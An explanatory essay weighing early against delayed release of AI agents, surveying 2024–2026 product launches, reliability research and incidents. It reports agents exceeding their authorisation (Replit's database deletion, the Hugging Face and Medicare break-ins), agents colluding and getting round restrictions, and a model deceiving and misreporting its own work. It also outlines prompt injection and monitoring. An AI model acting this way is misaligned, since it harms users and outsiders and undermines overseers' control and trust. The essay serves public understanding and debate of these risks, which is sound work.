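# Should AI labs release agents early to learn from use, or wait until they are reliable?

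## How labs have released AI agents so far

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal it has been given, deciding the steps itself. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon returns a list, while an agent can open the airline's site, choose a fare and pay for it. Since late 2024, the American companies OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) have released agents that browse the web, shop, write software or send email. The companies knew that these agents made mistakes, and often said so on the day of release.

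People asked much the same question about chatbots, but it is harder to answer for agents. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the reader can check or ignore it, whereas an agent may have already sent an email or emptied a folder by the time the user looks. An agent's mistakes can also affect people who never chose to use it, such as the recipient of that email.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what it learns from each step to make the next one safer.

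### From internal use to general availability

Labs generally release agents in stages. The first is usually internal use, when the lab's own staff work with the agent or run it in research. The lab then gives access to trusted testers, a small group of outsiders it chooses. In a research preview, some paying or selected users get the product while the lab still calls it unfinished. At general availability, any customer can use it and the lab no longer calls it a trial.

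"Early" and "late" are positions on this scale. Someone who wants a lab to wait may object to a research preview but not to a release to trusted testers. The labs' own labels do not always fit the scale. For example, a "public beta" is open to anyone who signs up, like a product in general availability, but the lab still calls it unfinished, like a research preview.

### The first releases, 2024 and 2025

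Anthropic was the first of the three labs to let outsiders use its agent. In October 2024, it released a public beta that let developers use a version of Claude that could look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, which measures how well a model uses a computer as a person would, Claude scored 14.9% working from screenshots, and 22% when allowed more steps per task. The next-best system scored 7.8%. Anthropic released the agent early, when it still failed almost four in five of these tasks at best, but its first users were developers, who had to build something around it before consumers could use it.

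Google started with a more limited release. In December 2024 it gave Project Mariner, an experimental Chrome extension, to trusted testers only. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before a purchase. In May 2025 Google offered it to American subscribers to its $250-a-month Ultra plan.

On 23 January 2025, within weeks of Google's first test, OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, then a $200-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described this research preview as "starting small". The limits were fairly tight. Users entered passwords and card numbers themselves. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to decline banking transactions. Users had to watch it work on email and financial sites.

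Tools for programmers moved through the stages faster. Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software from the programmer's command line, as a limited research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available three months later. OpenAI followed in May 2025 with Codex, which at launch worked on a copy of the user's code in a cloud environment with no internet access. OpenAI offered it first to Pro, Team and Enterprise customers, added subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan some weeks later, and made it generally available that October. Programmers keep old versions of their files and can review a change before accepting it, so releasing coding agents early was probably less risky than releasing browser agents early.

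Operator lasted about six months as a separate product. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, which could also write reports, run code and read from connected services such as Gmail. This time Plus and Team subscribers got access as well as Pro subscribers, but they were limited to 40 messages a month, compared with 400 for Pro. The agent was not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI kept Operator's confirmations and refusals and added more safeguards, but it told users in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the overall risk was higher than before because the agent had more tools and would reach more people. Under iterative deployment, then, each release may be better protected than the last and still carry more risk because more people use it.

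Anthropic was much slower with consumers than it had been with developers. In August 2025 it opened Claude for Chrome, an extension that acts inside the user's browser, to a pilot group of 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan. It blocked the extension from whole categories of site, including financial services, and gave prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, as its main reason for caution. All Max subscribers had access by November 2025 and all paying customers by December. Anthropic thus made both the earliest release of the period and one of the most restricted. Caution depended largely on who the first users were, which makes it hard to rank the three labs from bold to cautious.

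Like Mariner, Gemini Agent started on Google's most expensive plan, Ultra. Google released the agent, which carries out multi-step tasks from the Gemini app, to Ultra subscribers in the United States in November 2025. In January 2026 it added "auto browse" to Chrome, again only in the United States, for subscribers to the $20-a-month Pro plan as well as Ultra.

### Dots and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

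During 2026, OpenAI moved from agents that perform one task on request to agents that keep running. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reported that the company gave teams a research preview of agents that work in the cloud while the user is away. In July, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which MacRumors covered in *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). OpenAI has since marked its post on ChatGPT agent as outdated and directs readers to newer products.

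OpenAI took the largest step on 29 September 2026 with dots, which *Introducing dots* described as "always-on agents built to handle everything". *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) explained that each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop. When a dot has no assignment, it looks for ways to help, but its connections to the owner's apps are then read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a file. Any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a check that OpenAI calls auto-review, and a monitoring system can stop the agent. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that dots also ask before they permanently delete data or install software.

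Dots went through nearly every stage of the scale in public view. OpenAI's own teams used them to investigate bugs, and a few outsiders tried them before launch. One tester's dot found an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it and waited for his approval. The first paying users were on the Pro plan, which by then started at $100 a month, and on Business Premium. Large organisations could try a beta if their administrator switched it on. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI tested dots with selected Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide and to customers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, where regulatory approval had taken longer.

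OpenAI extended dots to Plus users nine weeks after launch, and caution was not the only reason for the wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two reasons for the narrow start: dots use a great deal of computing power, and a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI credited cheaper computing for the wider release, but also told reporters that work with Pro users had made dots more reliable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It published no figure for that improvement with the announcement. Competition added pressure to release dots more widely, because Meta had released Muse, a similar and mostly free agent, in the United States three weeks before dots. At the launch, Altman told reporters to expect a product "for billions of people someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused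 AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026).

Less than a day before it announced dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October and was meant to handle more demanding tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that in testing it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI cancelled the release and said it would put the work into making its next models safer, though some coverage, including TechSpot's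 *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, called this a delay. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both faults are worse in an agent than in a chatbot. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, explained in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that being given a goal does not by itself authorise a system to take every action that would help reach it, and that oversight is much harder without an accurate account of what the system did. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

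OpenAI's executives stressed to customers that dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned, meaning its behaviour stayed closer to what its makers intended. Astra had been public for only 26 days. OpenAI thus withheld a model and released a product in the same week, and saw no conflict between the two decisions. A lab that releases agents early may still apply a strict standard to the models they run on, but outsiders have only the lab's word for what that standard is.

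### What differed, and what still does

The table sets out the products in order of first outside access.

| Product | Date | First users | Limits at launch | When access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Oct 2024 | Developers | Public beta; advice to start with low-risk tasks | Open to developers generally from the first day |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Dec 2024 | Trusted testers | Active tab only; confirmation before purchases | May 2025, US Ultra subscribers |
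| Operator (OpenAI) | Jan 2025 | US Pro subscribers | User enters passwords; no banking transactions | July 2025, as part of ChatGPT agent |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Feb 2025 | Programmers in a limited preview | Permission before editing files or running commands | May 2025, general availability |
| Codex (OpenAI) | May 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise | Sealed cloud environment without internet | June 2025, Plus; October 2025, general availability |
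| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team | 40 or 400 messages a month; no bank transfers | Enterprise and Education soon after; newer products from 2026 |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Aug 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Blocked site categories; confirmation for risky actions | Nov 2025, all Max; Dec 2025, all paid plans |
| Gemini Agent (Google) | Nov 2025 | US Ultra subscribers | Confirmation before purchases and messages | Jan 2026, related "auto browse" for US Pro and Ultra |
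| Dots (OpenAI) | Sept 2026 | Pro and Business Premium | Read-only when unprompted; not in the EEA, UK or Switzerland | Dec 2026, Plus worldwide and the excluded regions |

The labs' agents had very different audiences at first, but that difference mostly disappeared. In early 2025 an ordinary American could buy Operator, while Mariner was still limited to testers and Anthropic's computer use was a tool for developers. A year later all three labs sold a browsing agent to subscribers paying about $20 a month. OpenAI took just under six months to expand from Operator's first users to these subscribers, Anthropic took under four months with Claude for Chrome, and Google took more than thirteen months from the first Mariner test. Dots reached them in nine weeks. Dots are now on every Plus, Pro and Business plan, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists them as on by default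 for Enterprise customers, a change that Ortiz dates to 13 January. The list does not include ChatGPT's free version.

The labs also began on different computers. Operator, ChatGPT agent and the first Codex ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, whereas Claude Code, Claude for Chrome and the first Mariner ran on the user's own. An agent in the user's browser can start with the user's email and shop accounts already open, so its mistakes can reach further than those of an agent in a remote browser, which starts out signed in to nothing. Each lab has since moved towards the others' approach. Google shifted Mariner to its own cloud machines in May 2025, then put auto browse back into the customer's Chrome. Anthropic added a cloud version of Claude Code in October 2025. OpenAI moved towards the user's computer. The desktop app for ChatGPT Work could reach the user's files and browser tabs, according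 to firesidealpha's newsletter account, *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, and dots can operate a laptop.

The labs agreed from the start that an agent should ask before it spends money, and dots still need approval for purchases. Other limits have loosened. In January 2025, OpenAI had users type their passwords themselves, where Operator could not see them. Since December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites through a password manager. Users are also no longer the only ones who decide what an agent may do. TechSpot reported that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and is working to keep out OpenAI's and Google's agents as well.

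## Does public use teach what testing cannot?

The case for releasing agents early rests on five claims: use reveals failures that tests miss, mistakes do less harm while agents are weak, labs fix the failures they find before more people get access, each system is similar enough to the last that lessons carry over, and users accept the risk once the lab has warned them. OpenAI has argued for most of these claims, and Anthropic has argued for the second.

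### 1. Use reveals failures that tests miss

Some of the best evidence for this comes from a model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring.

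Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI told it to post the results of one task only on Slack, the company's workplace chat, but it published them on a public website, as the benchmark's rules specified. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied the idea. In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. Each step could look harmless on its own even when the whole sequence had an outcome nobody would have approved, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this.

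OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

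That lesson supports trying a system out before release, since staff found these faults without any customers using it. Even the unwanted public post came from an internal evaluation, so a sufficiently realistic test did reveal that fault. OpenAI cited the episode as support for iterative deployment, but a critic who wants labs to wait could cite it just as well.

A defender of early release can reply that staff are too few and too alike. Customers bring requests that no employee would think of, and rare faults show up only in large numbers of conversations. For example, ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a fault OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The rate under the later GPT-5.4 was about 35 in 100,000, so a tester who read a thousand conversations would probably have seen no cases.

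OpenAI has since found a way to learn some of this without exposing anyone to the new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method, Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and an automated audit looks for unknown kinds. After release, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real conversations to check its forecasts.

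OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, forecasting the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The method also makes it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified almost all conventional test material as a test, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

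The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. It compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Where the comparison was possible, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. It would also have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But its forecast of the same fault in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and across all 20 behaviours it did no better than assuming no change.

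Deployment Simulation still depends on release, because the conversations it replays come from people who used an earlier model. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but a lab or auditor without recent customer data could still learn something about a chatbot. For agents, they used 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents and had another model simulate the software tools to avoid damaging real systems. A model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance. Internal use can thus supply data for testing coding agents, though it is a poorer guide to an agent that shops or sends email for strangers.

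The method also has limits. OpenAI does not expect it to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show it works when models' abilities change suddenly. It still weakens the case for releasing each new version to learn about it. It has less effect on the case for a first, limited release of a new kind of agent, since nobody has yet recorded how people use one.

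### 2. Mistakes cost less while agents are weak

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, its *Developing a computer use model* argued that it was better to start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high" than to give a much more dangerous model control of a computer for the first time. The company said its models then needed only the second level of safeguards on its own scale, but it expected that later models might need the third or fourth because they would pose catastrophic risks.

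Anthropic's 2024 agent, Claude, fit the argument. On the OSWorld test, it scored far below the 70 to 75% that people generally get. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. On another occasion, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Early release suits the agents of late 2026 much less well. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. Earlier models tended to give up, which acted as an unplanned safeguard that is now disappearing.

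The harm from releasing agents now has to be acceptable in itself, not merely less than the harm from discovering their faults later, in stronger agents. Someone could argue for release now because today's agents will look weak beside those of 2028, but the same argument would justify immediate release at any date, however much damage the agents could do, as long as they kept improving. Anthropic's reasoning still supports the narrower claim that a lab should try out a new power, such as control of a bank account, in a less capable model first.

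An agent that is bad at its job can still do serious damage by mistake if it has access to something valuable.

### 3. Labs fix what they learn before access widens

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs for customers, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also ignored a clear instruction to show every proposed change before making it. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it.

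Replit responded within days. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its system for undoing changes, and started building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

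So Replit did learn from public use, but it fixed a product already on sale only after Lemkin had lost time and, temporarily, a database. Replit later gave him the refund. It probably did not need a customer to learn this, because the incident exposed a missing precaution more than an unforeseeable behaviour. Keeping development work away from live data is ordinary practice in software engineering, and Replit could have insisted on it from the start.

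Defenders of early release can fairly reply that companies neglect precautions until a public failure makes them urgent. Even then, one company's fix does not protect another's customers. Vanlightly wrote about the Replit case and a few days later came across another, in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Google had hardly had time to learn from Replit, and the technical causes may have differed, but what happened to Lemkin did not make that user any safer.

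OpenAI came closer to what this premise requires with its long-running model, because it paused access, made changes and tested them before restoring access. Following that order is much easier with a small group of employees than with paying subscribers, who may already depend on the agent.

### 4. Progress is continuous, so today's lessons carry over

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the general theory behind iterative deployment. The company used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argued that, if there is no leap, it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release should also give society time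 to adapt. OpenAI contrasted this approach with its caution over GPT-2, a language model that it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was there at the time, objected to this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, which was already iterative deployment. He said that none of that caution depended on expecting a leap. He worried more that if people come to see past caution as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping".

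The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* by one of its researchers. The researcher pointed out that "continuous" progress follows the existing trend, which may be very fast. OpenAI itself expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than the last five centuries have. The researcher argued that being able to predict such a change would not make it manageable, and that uncertainty does not entitle a company to go ahead and find out what happens. In the researcher's view, a company that thinks its product might cause extinction has to show that it will not, and the public has never agreed to take that risk.

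MIRI's argument concerns AI far more intelligent than people, so it applies less to an agent that books restaurants. OpenAI partly agrees with MIRI. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that some future systems may be so risky that it would release them only to trusted users or in restricted settings. The two sides therefore disagree largely about when systems become that risky and who has to prove it.

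Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. ChatGPT's successive GPT-5 models roughly fit that description, and Deployment Simulation could use conversations with one version to forecast the next version's faults. OpenAI's long-running model does not fit it. That model had gained a new ability, and tests developed for models that work on shorter tasks missed its faults.

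### 5. Warned users accept the risk

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Sam Altman warned the public that he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental". PC Gamer reported that he advised against "high-stakes uses", or giving it much personal information, until OpenAI had been able to "study and improve it in the wild". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he recommended giving an agent only the access that a task requires. If an agent handled all of someone's email, for instance, a malicious message could trick it into revealing private data. He defended the launch by saying it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality".

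Altman's warning was franker than most product warnings, but he also admitted that attackers might succeed "in ways we can't predict". A user can agree to an experiment on those terms but cannot really weigh the danger. The Decoder objected that users, not OpenAI, would bear the consequences, and that with hundreds of millions of people on ChatGPT there would almost certainly be victims.

Some of those victims would never have seen the warning. If an agent with access to an inbox leaks a conversation, everyone in it loses privacy, but only the account's owner accepted any terms. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had already told Nolan in March 2025 that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

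OpenAI's best answer is that it limits what an agent can do to other people, for example by making it ask before it sends an email. That reduces the harm to outsiders, but they still haven't consented. Altman's advice about minimum access has also become harder to follow. Fourteen months after he gave it, OpenAI introduced dots, which are most useful when they can reach many of their owner's apps.

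### Incidents inside the labs in 2026

Three disclosures in 2026 showed that an unreleased agent can harm outsiders, so keeping an agent in the lab can still expose them to risks they never accepted.

The most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It began in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read only part of a very large record and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier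 signs of trouble.

OpenAI attributed that mainly to a research model it never intended to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. It said the test lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model attacked computer infrastructure in such a test more than a hundredfold.

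OpenAI also missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI's monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, the same day it published its lessons from the long-running model. One part of the company had learned to monitor whole sessions, but another part had not yet applied that lesson.

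The breach of an Australian Medicare portal also came from inside OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that an internal agent without the usual public safeguards broke into a government statistics service on 19 June while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach.

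Anthropic's cases likewise arose in testing and internal use, not in customers' accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites involved belonged to American federal, state or local government. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

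Waiting is therefore safe only if the lab also keeps the agent contained during testing. Hugging Face and the Australian government had not chosen to try an experimental product, so they saw no product warning and were not asked to confirm an agent's actions. An agent under test may also have fewer safeguards than one on sale, partly because the lab wants to see what it can do without them.

But these incidents do not show that release is safer. Labs test agents internally whether they release them early or late, and two of the three cases were at OpenAI, the company most committed to early release. Delaying a launch adds to the danger only if it leads to more internal use with live connections. Comparing the number of incidents in internal and public use would not show which is safer either, because a lab can search its own records for misbehaviour, while harm to customers is spread over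 many accounts and may go unreported.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice what happens inside a lab. Lemkin could post screenshots the day his database disappeared, whereas the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI was drafting a voluntary system for reporting such incidents.

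## When is an agent reliable and secure enough to release?

A lab that promises to wait until an agent is reliable has to decide what counts as reliable. Reliability is how consistently an agent does what was asked, across repeated attempts and changed conditions, without harmful errors. A high average test score is not enough, because two agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of a set of tasks on average. One always succeeds at the same 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding at any task on each attempt. An owner can learn to give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second might fail at any task, even one it has completed before.

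*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

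### How small errors add up

Agents work in many steps, so even a low error rate per step can make whole tasks fail often. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to get 99.95% of its steps right, or make about one error in every 2,000 steps.

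The assumption that errors are independent is too simple, mainly because agents can notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but corrects four in five of those errors has an effective error rate of 1%, which raises its success on the 20-step task from 36% to 82%. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands a request may get many steps wrong in that task and none in the next, so the same number of wrong steps causes fewer failed tasks than the formula predicts. But correction comes too late once a payment or email has been sent, and an agent can only correct mistakes it notices.

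### What the 2026 measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

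Over those 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones, while accuracy rose much faster. The models handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

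The results were mixed on whether agents can detect their own failures. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did. But on the general tasks, newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse. This limits how much self-correction can help agents complete long tasks.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can change independently than that the reliability of today's agents is still not improving.

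METR instead measures how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and it is far shorter. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

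Real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their bank account. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

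The 50% horizon has grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Cotra's middle forecast in January was 24 hours by the end of the year.

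The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

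METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The November tests also included work that calls for judgment, and the models did much worse on it. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

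### How well the scepticism of 2025 has aged

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. A year later, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they had not. He granted that coding agents had become impressive but found nothing equivalent for other work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. In autumn 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "the Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate description than the year of the agent. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak control of risks.

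Much of this no longer holds because agents have improved. An agent that can finish a week's programming is well beyond what Newport described, and engineers have become more optimistic. In the autumn of 2026 the newsletter Latent Space urged its readers to be "far, far more unreasonable" in what they expect of agents, though OpenAI had given it generous trial access. Newport's doubts about work outside programming have held up better, since METR and Epoch still found the models' judgment lacking. Gartner's forecast still has a year to run.

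Reliability does not always improve from one model to the next, so a lab that waits for the next model may get a less reliable one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Within weeks, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authority well enough.

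How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. They also keep harmful errors out of their overall score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would look good on average. The number of users also matters, so a lab should hesitate to release some agents that an individual owner could reasonably accept. An agent that takes one harmful action in 10,000 may never cause a problem for a given owner, but if a million people each have it take ten actions a day, it will take about a thousand harmful actions daily.

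### Why hijacking is a separate problem

None of these measurements cover deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues left out of their study. A reliable agent may even be more useful to an attacker, because once hijacked it will carry out the attacker's instructions competently.

Prompt injection works because a language model reads instructions, such as its owner's request, and data, such as a web page or a stranger's email, as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only the owner, but the model still has to interpret the labels, and a well-placed sentence in the email can mislead it. Older software had a comparable weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a form. Programmers largely solved it by making the database treat whatever people type strictly as data. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to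 separate instructions from data in language models.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote in June 2025 that it is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that manages someone's email has all three almost by definition, so a malicious email can make it send its owner's files to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft, but a hijacked agent with no way to send data could still delete the files.

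### What attack success rates measure

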